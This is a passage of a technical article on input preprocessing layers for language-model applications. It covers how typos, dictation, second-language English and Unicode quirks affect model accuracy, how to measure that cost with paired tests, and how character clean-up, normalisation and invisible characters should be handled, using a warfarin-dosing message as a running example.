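# Input preprocessing layers for language-model applications: normalising, translating and summarising noisy user messages

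## What an input preprocessing layer does

An input preprocessing layer is software that changes a user's message before a language model reads it. It may remove invisible characters, correct spelling, or translate, reword or summarise the message. The raw message is the text the user sent, and the processed message is the layer's output. In the simplest design, the model receives only the processed message. The idea is older than today's language models. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of how language software handles spelling errors, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) describe spelling correction as a common first step in industrial systems whose core is designed for clean text.

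Developers often test a language-model application on tidy messages. Real users type on phones, dictate, switch languages halfway through and forget what they were asking. An input preprocessing layer converts their messages into something closer to what the developers tested. The layer is worth having if it improves more answers than it harms. The harm is easy to overlook because a processed message nearly always looks better than the raw one.

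Here is an invented message to a pharmacy's chat assistant about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting:

> missed tonites warfrin, can i take 2 of the 5mg tmrw, NOT the 3mg

Some of the message is plainly noise. The layer could change "tonites", "warfrin" and "tmrw" to "tonight's", "warfarin" and "tomorrow", capitalise the "i" and add a question mark, and a pharmacist would give the same answer. But it has to preserve the identity of the drug, the missed dose, the two days, the two tablets, the 5mg and "NOT the 3mg", which suggests that the user has two strengths at home. Lowercasing "NOT" would lose little, but the word itself has to stay. The message doesn't give the user's usual dose, so two 5mg tablets may or may not be double it. A tidy version such as "Can I double my warfarin dose tomorrow?" therefore asserts something the user never said.

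### Tokens, and what a typo does to them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, rather than as letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model then looks up a list of values for each number and computes with those values. The tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, which its designers derive from a large body of text, mostly by frequency, so common words get their own token while rare words are split into several.

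A typo turns a common word into a rare string, which a tokeniser may split into fragments. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenisers, gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2. When the last two letters are swapped, GPT-4o's tokeniser produces "doct" and "ro", while Llama's produces "do", "ct" and "ro". The model must then work out the word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence. Some fragments are misleading. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "youneg", a typo for "young", becomes "you" and "neg". In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a stray "f" in "development" produces "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment".

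The effect of a misspelling depends on how familiar it is to the model. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, a tokeniser built from web pages full of "teh" is likely to have a token for "teh". By the same reasoning, "tmrw" may cause a model very little trouble and "warfrin" rather more. A correctly spelled word can also cause errors if it is the wrong word. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week led six of the fourteen small models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained for their comparison to answer wrongly, although both words have their own tokens. A spelling checker that looks words up one at a time would also miss this error.

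In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) altered test questions in eighteen ways, from neighbouring-key slips to the rewording that dictation software applies. The share of a question's original tokens that survived an alteration had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while the share of new tokens was hardly correlated with it. A preprocessing layer also alters tokens. It restores a familiar sequence when it corrects "warfrin", but destroys one when it rewords text that was already fine. The most damaging alteration was a clean-up step that compressed the question into textbook form. It left 52% of the tokens in place and lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and every question was in English, so the ranking of the alterations is more useful than the sizes of their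 effects.

### Noisy input and the operating band

Sperduti and Moreo found no agreed definition of a misspelling, or of "noise", which many researchers use as a synonym. Some words also have more than one standard form, such as "labor" and "labour". To judge a preprocessing layer, we can simply define noise relative to the system. A message is noisy if typos, slang, dictation, mixed languages or rambling make it differ from the clean text the builders tested on, and the sender did not intend to deceive. This includes much that nobody would call a mistake, such as Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s", or a "wow" with ten extra letters for emphasis. It excludes look-alike characters that a spammer uses to get past a filter.

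An application's operating band is the range of inputs that its builders have tested and on which its error rate stays within the limit they set. If they tested an assistant only in English, an error-free question in Turkish is outside its band, even if the model would answer it correctly.

Accuracy may drop sharply once a message contains enough errors. When Hu and colleagues added more and more typing errors, accuracy held until about 12% of the words contained one, then fell. On a set of school mathematics problems, it was 30 to 40 points lower once every word contained an error. The distribution of errors also mattered, and three errors in each of a fifth of the words reduced accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of half the words. Three of the fourteen words in the warfarin message are nonstandard, about 21%, which would put it past the threshold if the 12% figure applied.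 It probably does not, since "tonites" and "tmrw" are conventional informal spellings and the experiment used mechanical typing errors.

For messages outside the band, the builders can extend the band, by testing there and improving whatever fails, or they can use a layer to move the messages inside it. However, the band describes how well the application answers the text that reaches the model, and a layer can change what that text means. If a layer drops the "NOT", the model receives a neat question about taking the 3mg tablets. That question is inside the band and the model may well answer it correctly, but it is not the question the user asked.

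### The layer as a function

If *x* is the raw message, *f* the model and *T* the preprocessing step, the user gets *f*(*x*) without a layer and *f*(*T*(*x*)) with one. Two steps in a row give *f*(*T*₂(*T*₁(*x*))), and their order matters because an English spelling corrector that runs before a translator will miscorrect Turkish words. In every case, the answer should be judged by whether it suits the user's original message *x*, even if *T*(*x*) means something different.

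Comparing *f*(*x*) with *f*(*T*(*x*)) for each message gives four possible results: both answers are right, both are wrong, the step corrected a wrong answer, or it made a right answer wrong. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), a rewriter trained on multilingual reasoning questions corrected 402 answers and made 110 right answers wrong. Overall accuracy would show only the net gain of 292, not the 110 answers that were better without rewriting. By contrast, in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a language model rewrote 648 financial questions before a document search, which improved the results for 122 of them and worsened the results for 225. Some changes in any such comparison are due to chance. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed.

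A *T* that only repairs errors is hard to build because it works from the text alone, and people who mean different things can write the same text. For example, *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) reports finding "Zorfan" in nursing-home records where the writer meant Zofran. A rule that replaces every unknown word with the nearest known one fixes this error, but it also rewrites the correctly spelled name of a drug that came on the market after the dictionary was compiled. The paper notes that dictionary methods raise many false alarms on such names. Once *T* has turned two different messages into the same processed text, *f* receives identical input for both, so no improvement in the model can tell them apart, even if they called for different answers.

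A model can answer wrongly even when a question's meaning is preserved, because it handles some phrasings better than others. Hu and colleagues had a language model judge which altered questions still asked the same thing. Among those, accuracy on spoken-style questions and their cleaned-up versions was on average 7.4% lower than on the written originals. Removing visible noise does not always restore accuracy. Adding "um" and "like" to clean questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting such fillers from spoken-style questions did not improve it.

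So a preprocessing step is guaranteed to be harmless only on messages it leaves unchanged. This matters more as models improve, because fixing a typo doesn't help a model that can already handle it, but any change can still damage the message.

### From character clean-up to summaries

The usual steps form a rough order according to how much of the message each may change.

1. Character clean-up replaces unusual encodings of letters and spaces with standard ones (Unicode, the common standard for digital text, often has several codes for what looks like one character). It can lose a distinction that the style of a character carried. Altıntaş and colleagues found that one tokeniser coped well with decorative letters because it converts them to plain ones, and for the same reason cannot reproduce them.

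2. Spelling correction changes individual words, and can lose a name, a drug or a dialect form that was right to begin with.

3. Translation replaces nearly every word while aiming to keep every statement, and can lose a specialised term. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, record a Chinese translation that turned Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, into "soybean".

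4. Rewriting may also change the order and structure of what the user said, and can lose the difference between what the user stated and what such messages normally contain. When language models rewrote patients' own accounts of their illness in *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 34% of the rewrites of two conversational styles gave an age that the patient had not, and 19% to 29%, depending on the style, contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that appeared nowhere in the original.

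5. Summarising may leave whole statements out, and can lose the condition on which the answer depends. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) describes the same failure in rewrites that compressed short, simple questions too far, so that the model answered wrongly what it had previously got right.

The order ranks the steps by how much freedom each has, which is a poor guide to how much harm a particular product does. A good modern translator may well be safer than a crude spelling corrector. In the Google Translate study, which tested the software of 2019 and 2020, volunteers judged that 330 of 400 translated discharge instructions kept their meaning. The rate was 94% for Spanish but 55% for Armenian, and one Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile". *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*,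 a later hospital comparison covering Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, found no harmful errors from ChatGPT-4, though it called for human oversight. Both studies tested translation out of English for patients to read, whereas a preprocessing layer usually translates into English.

Changes to a message get steadily harder to check from normalising to translating to summarising. After a spelling correction, a program can compare the raw and processed messages word by word and show every change. After a translation, it can match little more than numbers and some names. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so if it drops "NOT the 3mg" from a user's message, the omission looks intentional.

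### Where the layer sits

In a chat assistant, the layer typically runs after the user sends a message and before the application passes it to the model. The user still sees the raw message on screen, while the model receives the processed version. If the application stores the processed version in the conversation history, the model receives it again on every later turn, so a wrong correction in the first message persists without the user seeing any sign of it. Logs and safety filters can use either version or both. Logging only the processed messages is a mistake, because developers then can't find out what the layer got wrong.

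A document-search assistant combines a search system, which fetches passages from a collection, with a model, which answers from those passages. The designer can send a rewritten query to the search system and still give the model the raw question, which somewhat limits the harm from a bad rewrite. For example, one rewriter in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* turned a personal-finance question about "taking over payments" into one about e-commerce platforms. The search may then return the wrong passages, but a model that also has the raw question has some chance of disregarding them.

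In a voice interface the raw message is audio, which usually only the speech recogniser receives. Its transcript may already contain wrong words. Dictation tools such as Typeless then use a language model to clean and reformat the transcript, and Hu and colleagues observe that the speaker might not proofread the result before it is sent. The developer of the application that receives the text may not know it was preprocessed, because it looks typed. If someone dictates the warfarin question and the tool removes the "not", no later component has a version that would reveal the mistake.

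## Measuring how much noisy input costs

Before building a preprocessing layer, a developer should find out whether noise makes the application fail. Comparing its accuracy on messy and tidy messages isn't enough to show this, because people who write messily may also ask different things. For example, a parent typing one-handed about a feverish child asks a different kind of question from a pharmacist checking a drug interaction. If the parent gets the worse answer, the typos may not be the cause.

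### The paired test

In a paired test, the same model answers a clean and a noisy version of each question, and the tester marks both answers against the same key. The model's settings and the instructions around the question stay the same, so any difference comes from the noise or from chance. Chance alone can change many answers (7.5% changed between Hu and colleagues' two clean runs), so the tester should also run the clean questions a second time and use a significance test to check whether the noise has an effect beyond chance.

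The usual summary is the performance drop rate, the share of the clean accuracy that the noise removes:

drop rate = 1 − (noisy accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

For example, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, gave four models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 got 85.7% of the clean questions right, 84.9% with one typo for every ten words, and 80.8% with seven typos for every ten words. Its drop rate is 1 − 84.9/85.7, or 0.9%, at the lower typo rate and 1 − 80.8/85.7, or 5.7%, at the higher one.

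The drop rate lets us compare models of different strength, but it is misleading when accuracy is close to chance. On questions with four options, a model that scores 30% on clean text will score about 25% by guessing if noise makes the questions unreadable, which is a drop rate of only 17%. That model would look more robust than one that falls from 90% to 70%, a drop rate of 22%. It's therefore best to state the clean and noisy accuracies alongside the rate.

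The drop rate, like any change in overall accuracy, is a net figure. If, out of a hundred answers, noise makes eight wrong and happens to correct three, a perfect clean-up would fix the eight but lose the three.

### What typos cost

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages on paired clean and noisy text. They made the noisy versions with MULTYPO, a program they wrote to add typing errors. It picks words at random, weighted by length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. Typos are more likely in the middle and at the end of a word. The program replaces a letter with a neighbour on that language's keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two that are typed with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged so that typos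 cannot alter the arithmetic the model has to do.

With one typo for every ten words, the largest Gemma model (12 billion parameters) scored 3.7% lower than on clean text, and the smallest (1 billion) scored 9.9% lower. In the OLMo family, the largest model dropped 4.3% and the smallest 9.5%. In the Qwen family, however, the largest and smallest models both dropped 5.7% and the middle one 8.2%, so larger models tended to be more resistant to typos, but not always. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more resistant to typos, and neither did putting more worked examples in the prompt.

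The language mattered about as much as the model. At the same typo rate, changes in English scores ranged from a 5.6% drop for Qwen to a slight improvement for Gemma. On Hindi, scores for the three model families fell by between 8.6% and 10.0%, and on Bengali, Qwen's score fell by 17.5%. OLMo's fell by only 5.9% on Bengali, but its clean score there was 20.3, which left little room for a drop. Hu and colleagues found that models tolerate typing errors until about 12% of words contain one, but they used English questions, and these results suggest that the finding doesn't carry over to every language. Zhao and colleagues also found that typos harm translation into English more than translation out of it, which is a disadvantage for a layer that translates users' messages into English.

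Typos affect some tasks much more than others. Scores for deciding whether one sentence follows from another barely fell at the lowest typo rate, while the Qwen models' scores on school mathematics problems fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. A reader can often judge whether two sentences agree from the gist, but a mathematics problem takes several steps, and misreading a word in any of them can make the answer wrong.

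All of these models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are useful to someone who runs a small model on their own hardware but are a poor guide to what a leading commercial model does. Liu and colleagues used the same typo generator on two small models and two much larger ones, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also rewrote each question in beginner's English, with errors such as missing articles that are typical of speakers of one of eight first languages. The table gives ChatGPT-5.2's percentage scores with seven typos per ten words, far more than most people make, and with second-language English but no typos. The second-language score for MMLU is an average over the eight first languages.

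| Task | Clean | Severe typos | Drop rate | Second-language English | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.7 | 80.8 | 5.7% | 70.4 | 17.8% |
| AlpacaFarm (open requests, scored by how often a judge prefers the answer to a reference) | 92.2 | 91.4 | 0.9% | 85.8 | 6.9% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 78.4 | 52.9 | 32.5% | 64.3 | 18.0% |

How well a model copes with typos depends on the task. At the same typo rate, the same model loses almost nothing on one task and a third of its score on another. IFEval scores probably fall more because its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as using a particular word. If a typo hits that word, the model may follow the wrong instruction. Applications that have to carry out precise requests will probably see losses closer to IFEval's than to AlpacaFarm's.

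On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, second-language English lowered accuracy by about 10 to 12 percentage points and severe typos by about 3. All four models behaved almost identically, so the larger ones had no advantage on this test. A spelling corrector would at best have recovered the roughly 3 points lost to typos.

Among the small models, Llama-3-8B fell from 69.2% to 58.7% on MMLU at the lowest typo rate, but on questions already in second-language English, the same typos lowered its score by only about one point. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to saturation, meaning that a model already doing badly has less accuracy to lose. Another possibility is that the clean score of 69.2% is too high, as it is exactly the same as Qwen's.

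Real messages often combine several kinds of noise, and their effects don't combine predictably. On MMLU, second-language English lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by 15.3 points and severe typos lowered it by 4.9. Together they lowered it by 19.7, close to the sum of 20.2. Liu and colleagues report a much larger gap between the combined drop and the sum for this model, but their own accuracy table doesn't support that. On MT-Bench, which uses another model to score longer conversations, the combination lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by more than the sum of the separate drops. Developers whose users write in a second language on their phones should test both kinds of noise together.

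OpenAI has released stronger models since ChatGPT-5.2, and anyone using one should rerun the test instead of borrowing these numbers.

### When a slip destroys the word

A typing slip in English usually leaves most of the word intact, but in Japanese it can change every character. Most people type Japanese by spelling the sounds in Roman letters, which software called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. Someone who wants the word for "participation" types "sanka" and gets 参加. If they type "sanak" instead, the software produces 三亜k, which is nonsense.

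Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested five kinds of input error on eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy on the clean questions was 60.9%. It changed as follows:

- Swapping two keystrokes before conversion lowered it to 56.2%, a drop rate of 7.7%.
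- Pressing a wrong key before conversion lowered it to 54.2%, a drop rate of 11.0%.
- Choosing the wrong word among several that sound the same gave 60.5%.
- Typing an English word with the Japanese converter switched on, so that "tanh" becomes "たｎｈ", gave 60.9%.
- Using the wide forms of Latin letters and digits gave 61.0%.

Errors hurt performance when they wiped out an ordinary word. The models could handle wrong homophones, even though these look worse to a human reader because they put a real but absurd word in the sentence. In one question about which games console has an eight-button controller, the word for "currently" became "original sin", and the models could still answer from the rest of the question.

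These results don't establish that a layer can ignore homophones. Mibayashi and Ohshima altered only the questions and left the four answer options clean. A model can infer much of a question's meaning from a list of games consoles, but a user's message doesn't come with such a list. The last two alterations also affect only Latin letters and digits, which many everyday Japanese questions don't contain, so an average over all questions may hide a drop in performance on the few that do.

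Three of the eleven were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and could use them to work out a damaged word. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 70.8% to 61.5% when wrong keys were pressed, a drop rate of 13.1%, which is worse than the average. A version with further Japanese training by reinforcement learning lost 13.7%, and one with ordinary further training lost 8.0%. The researchers capped these models' output at 1,024 tokens, so part of the loss could come from models using up their tokens on deciphering the question before they answered. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in small Qwen models on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where accuracy generally fell as they added typos. Both results come from small models, so they don't show how the largest reasoning models behave, which have far more capacity and room to think.

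### Missing facts cost more than typos

Medical messages are useful for studying the limits of clean-up because a single word can determine the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared typos and wrong homophones with the removal of words on three tasks: labelling the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older and smaller medical language model.

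Noise often did little. Across 270 comparisons, performance rose or fell by less than 5% in 151. When the researchers grouped the results by type of alteration, with 24 conditions for each type, they found the following:

| Alteration | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
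| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Only removing words caused collapses, and it never helped. This is probably because a model can still identify the disease from a misspelling like "diabtes", but not from a gap. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the highest level of removal took out half of the words while the highest level of homophones replaced 30%. But typos also went up to 50%, and they caused no collapses.

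The improvements deserve some suspicion. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract about gallbladder cancer that is labelled "digestive diseases" in the answer key. The model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour), which was marked wrong. When the alterations affected key words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to digestive disease and gained a point, even though it had lost the most important fact in the text. Anyone running a paired test should read a sample of the answers that changed, in both directions, before trusting the totals.

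When a message omits a fact, a model may assume one without flagging the gap. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in omitted details and answered 41.1% of the time. Character clean-up and spelling correction can't recover a fact that was never in the message. A rewriting step could make things worse by adding the assumed detail itself, leaving the model no sign that anything was missing.

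Lost information may also explain part of the second-language results. Liu and colleagues' rewriting tool is meant to keep the meaning of each question while restricting it to a beginner's English. That seems feasible for a story about someone washing a car, but it's much harder for a university question on law or physics, where the meaning often depends on the exact term. ChatGPT-5.2's drop of 15 points on MMLU could therefore come partly from difficulty with unusual grammar and partly from questions that have lost some of their content. To separate these causes, a tester could ask subject experts to answer both the original and the rewritten questions. If the experts also do worse on the rewritten ones, the rewriting has removed something they needed.

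### Spacing, capitals and tone

A model's accuracy can stay level while its advice gets riskier. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that shouldn't affect their treatment and checked whether the models' recommendations changed. The messages came from invented cancer cases and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each message three times. The researchers used the smaller Llama model to record whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or other resource.

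The researchers also reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any alteration. The figures below show the remaining changes, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home. "Less care" means that the model switched to telling a patient to stay at home, and "wrongly less care" means that clinicians' answers disagreed with that advice.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Less care | Wrongly less care |
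|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of characters | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The effect of typos on "less care" was too small to distinguish from chance. Extra spaces and missing capitals had clearer effects, although a human reader would hardly notice either fault. They are also the easiest faults to fix. A program can remove extra spaces without understanding the message, though restoring capitals takes more judgement because of names and abbreviations.

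Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, because recommendations that went from wrong to right offset those that went from right to wrong. For a pharmacy or a hospital, wrongly telling someone to stay at home is usually a worse mistake than sending them to a doctor unnecessarily, so a paired test there should count the two errors separately. The effects also varied by patient group. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

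In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 points when the model held a conversation with a simulated patient and by 7.5 points when a summary replaced the conversation. These figures are hard to interpret because seven very different alterations, including capital letters and exclamation marks, all lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points in every setting. That uniformity suggests that something common to all the altered runs may have contributed. The models are also old by now.

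Tone had the largest effect on the advice, but it isn't noise in the sense used here. To create an uncertain tone, the researchers had a small Llama model add expressions such as "maybe", "sort of" and "I suppose". If a patient writes that they "maybe sort of" have chest pain, a doctor may reasonably treat this as weaker evidence than a plain statement. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how models and clinicians respond to changes in gender, style and format, also notes that some altered forms may hide or downplay clinical information. So some changes in treatment could be correct responses to a message whose meaning has changed slightly.

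A layer that strips out the hedges would make the advice more consistent by removing the patient's doubt. Colourful language is better to remove, because a doctor learns little from "good heavens", but the layer would have to distinguish such phrases from "the worst headache of my life", which doctors take seriously.

### Finding out what clean-up can recover

An ordinary paired test compares raw and clean text, so it can't show how many failures come from missing facts. A third version of each message solves this. For the warfarin question, the three would be:

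1. The raw message, exactly as the user typed it.
2. A cleaned message, in which a person has corrected the spelling and punctuation but added nothing. It still doesn't give the user's usual dose.
3. A completed message, which adds the usual dose from the user's record or from a follow-up question.

Suppose an assistant correctly answers 140 of 200 raw messages, 146 of the cleaned ones and 172 of the completed ones (invented numbers). Careful human clean-up gains six answers, which is a sensible upper estimate of what an automatic cleaner could gain. Adding the missing facts gains another 26. The developer should then work on getting the assistant to ask for the dose, because a spelling corrector would probably recover at most about six of those 32 answers.

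For both the raw and the cleaned warfarin messages, the right response may be to ask what the usual dose is or to send the user to a pharmacist. If the marker gives credit only for a final answer about the tablets, a model that guesses will score higher than one that asks. The person who cleans the messages should also keep the tone unchanged. If they remove a "maybe", any effect of losing that word will look like an effect of spelling.

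### Artificial typos and real messages

Nearly all the results above come from clean questions that researchers damaged on purpose, which is convenient because the correct answers are already known. However, the measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the damage is done. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on three kinds of typos: random ones that ignore the keyboard layout, keyboard-based ones generated by MULTYPO, and ones taken from Wikipedia editors' corrections. At four typos per ten words, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 26.0% with the random typos, 36.2% with the Wikipedia typos and 42.7% with MULTYPO. At seven per ten, the figures were 12.0%, 16.4% and 38.8%. A developer who tested with random typos would therefore estimate a much larger loss than one who used MULTYPO at the same nominal typo rate.

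Some of the Wikipedia errors replace one word with another and change the meaning, so they aren't a pure measure of typing mistakes either. People also didn't find MULTYPO's errors fully convincing. They judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, against about 5 for sentences with random typos, and in Arabic it did no better than the random typos.

Real messages differ from all of these. MULTYPO imitates a physical keyboard, while many people type on a touchscreen with autocorrect, which tends to replace a typo with a correctly spelled wrong word. It leaves numbers unchanged, but a user can easily type 50mg for 5mg. It also puts errors in every question, whereas many real messages may contain none and a few may be almost unreadable. Many real misspellings are familiar ones such as "teh", which are easier for a model than random slips. Other differences make real messages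 harder. Lou and Shin point to a survey of US federal courts in which judges and clerks complained that people without lawyers leave out material facts and bury others in the story. They argue that legal benchmarks mostly contain questions that lawyers have tidied up, so the scores show the best a model can do rather than the results people without lawyers will get.

Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models on 100 law-exam questions. Typos generally lowered accuracy and changed how the models ranked. Lou and Shin caution that with only 100 questions, the change in ranking could easily be luck. Even so, the result is reason enough to compare candidate models on noisy messages as well as clean ones.

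To measure how much noisy input hurts a particular application's performance, it's better to clean real messages than to add noise to clean questions.

1. Draw a random sample from the raw logs, before any layer has touched the text, within whatever consent and privacy rules apply. Replace personal names with invented ones and keep the original kind of error, because a neat placeholder would remove some of the noise.
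2. Add extra messages from small but important groups, such as speakers of a less common language or people who dictate. Report their results separately, and give them their true weight in any overall figure.
3. Have two people independently write the cleaned version of each noisy message. If they disagree about what the user meant, set the message aside as ambiguous. It has no agreed clean version, and the assistant should probably ask a question.
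4. Have someone who knows the subject write down what a good answer must contain, working from the raw message and any context the assistant also has.
5. Run both versions on the same model, repeat the clean run, and record every answer that changes along with its direction.

Logs don't include people who gave up before sending anything, or who stopped using the assistant after a bad answer. Testers can find some of these cases by looking at conversations that end abruptly or in which a user rephrases the same question. They should study these conversations separately, since selecting messages because they failed will exaggerate the overall effect of noisy input.

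The random sample also shows how common noise is, which the drop rate leaves out. Joshi and colleagues quote an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo, but it comes from a 2004 paper on search queries, so it is only good for illustration. Suppose an assistant with ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU receives 1,000 messages, 140 of them noisy. If all 140 had the severe typo rate, the assistant would answer about 113 of them correctly instead of 120. At one typo for every ten words, it would lose about one correct answer. It would also answer about 737 of the 860 clean messages correctly. A preprocessing layer that made 1% of those correct answers wrong would lose about seven, as many as the severe typos.

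## Cleaning characters, spacing and encoding

If a layer that spoils 1% of correct answers can do as much harm as severe typos, it makes sense to start with steps that leave most messages untouched. Character clean-up follows fixed rules, needs no language model and always gives the same output for the same input. The warfarin message contains only plain English letters, digits, punctuation and single spaces, so every step below would return it unchanged, including the misspelling "warfrin".

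A sensible order is to decode the bytes, apply a normal form, deal with invisible characters, check for look-alike letters and then tidy the spacing.

### Decoding the bytes

Computers send text as bytes, and an encoding is the rule that turns bytes into characters. Most current software uses UTF-8, so text from an older system that used a different encoding can be misread. Suppose a pharmacy database exports "50µg" in Latin-1, an older encoding that stores "µ" as a single byte that isn't valid UTF-8 on its own. A decoder that silently drops that byte gives the model "50g", a million times the dose. If the decoder inserts the standard replacement character instead, the model receives "50�g", which at least shows that a character is missing.

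Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, argues that dropping malformed bytes is more dangerous than either reporting an error or inserting a marker. The safe default is therefore to decode strictly as UTF-8 and mark whatever fails. If text comes from a system whose encoding the developer knows, the layer should use that encoding instead. Guessing the encoding is risky because a wrong guess may not cause an error. For example, the two UTF-8 bytes for "é" are also valid Latin-1, which decodes them as "Ã©".

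### Choosing a normal form

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point. The letter "é" has its own code point, U+00E9, but a device can also store it as a plain "e" followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. The two versions look identical on screen, but they don't match when a program compares them, and a tokeniser may split them differently.

A Unicode normal form is a rule for choosing one encoding when the same text can be encoded in several ways. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes how to produce the form called NFC. A program splits every composed character into its parts, puts the accents in a fixed order, and recombines whatever it can. "é" becomes U+00E9 whether it was stored as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent. NFC merges only sequences that should always look and behave the same.

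A second form, NFKC, also replaces different-looking variants of the same character with a standard version. It converts the full-width digits that East Asian keyboards produce to ordinary digits, and splits ligatures, which are single characters that stand for two or more joined letters.

| Raw text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + separate accent | é | é |
| ５０ (full-width) | ５０ | 50 |
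| ﬁ (ligature) | ﬁ | fi |
| x² | x² | x2 |
| 1½ | 1½ | 11⁄2 |

In the last two rows, NFKC changes the meaning of the text. It turns x² = 9, which has the solutions 3 and −3, into "x2 = 9", which looks like a variable called x2 whose value is 9. In "take 1½ tablets", it expands the fraction without putting a space before it, so 1½ becomes 11⁄2 and the dose appears to be eleven halves.

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting everything to lower case. NFC is the safe default for messages, and it's quick because most text is already in NFC and a program only has to confirm that. NFKC suits narrow fields such as order numbers, and the hidden keys that a search system uses to match words. A developer who wants to fix ligatures and full-width digits in messages can use a short list to convert only those characters. Converting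 widths may help only a little, since full-width letters and digits barely affected the models in the Japanese typing study.

### Invisible characters

Text copied from a web page or a PDF often contains invisible characters. Most have a legitimate purpose, and the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains what the main ones are for. The defaults in this table are a cautious starting point for messages and are not part of the Unicode standard.

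| Character | Purpose | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab, line break | Layout | Keep | Convert different line-break codes to one |
| Other control codes | Instructions to devices or programs | Remove | A file format that relies on them |
| No-break space | A space where a line may not break | Replace with an ordinary space | Numbers such as "10 000" |
| Soft hyphen | A place where a long word may break | Remove | Questions about typesetting |
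| Zero width space | A word boundary without a visible gap | Remove between Latin letters | Keep in Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese |
| Joiner and non-joiner | Control over how neighbouring characters connect | Keep | Remove between Latin letters |
| Variation selector | A particular form of the character before it | Remove | Keep one after an emoji or a Chinese character |

The joiners need the most care, because code that deletes every "zero width" character will corrupt text in some languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. Both are correct Persian, so a spelling checker that checks single words would miss the change. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a joiner. Joiners also combine several emoji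 into one, as UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey · Chapter 8* mentions. Deleting them can split a family emoji into separate people.

The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing the zero-width non-joiner in internet names and similar identifiers when it falls between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, it recommends allowing either the zero-width joiner or the non-joiner after a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. A preprocessing layer can use these rules, but it also needs a rule for emoji, which they don't cover.

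Removing invisible characters can leave text that is no longer in NFC, so the layer should apply NFC again afterwards. For example, NFC can't combine an "e" with its accent while a zero-width space sits between them, but it can once the space is removed.

### What happens when invisible characters stay in

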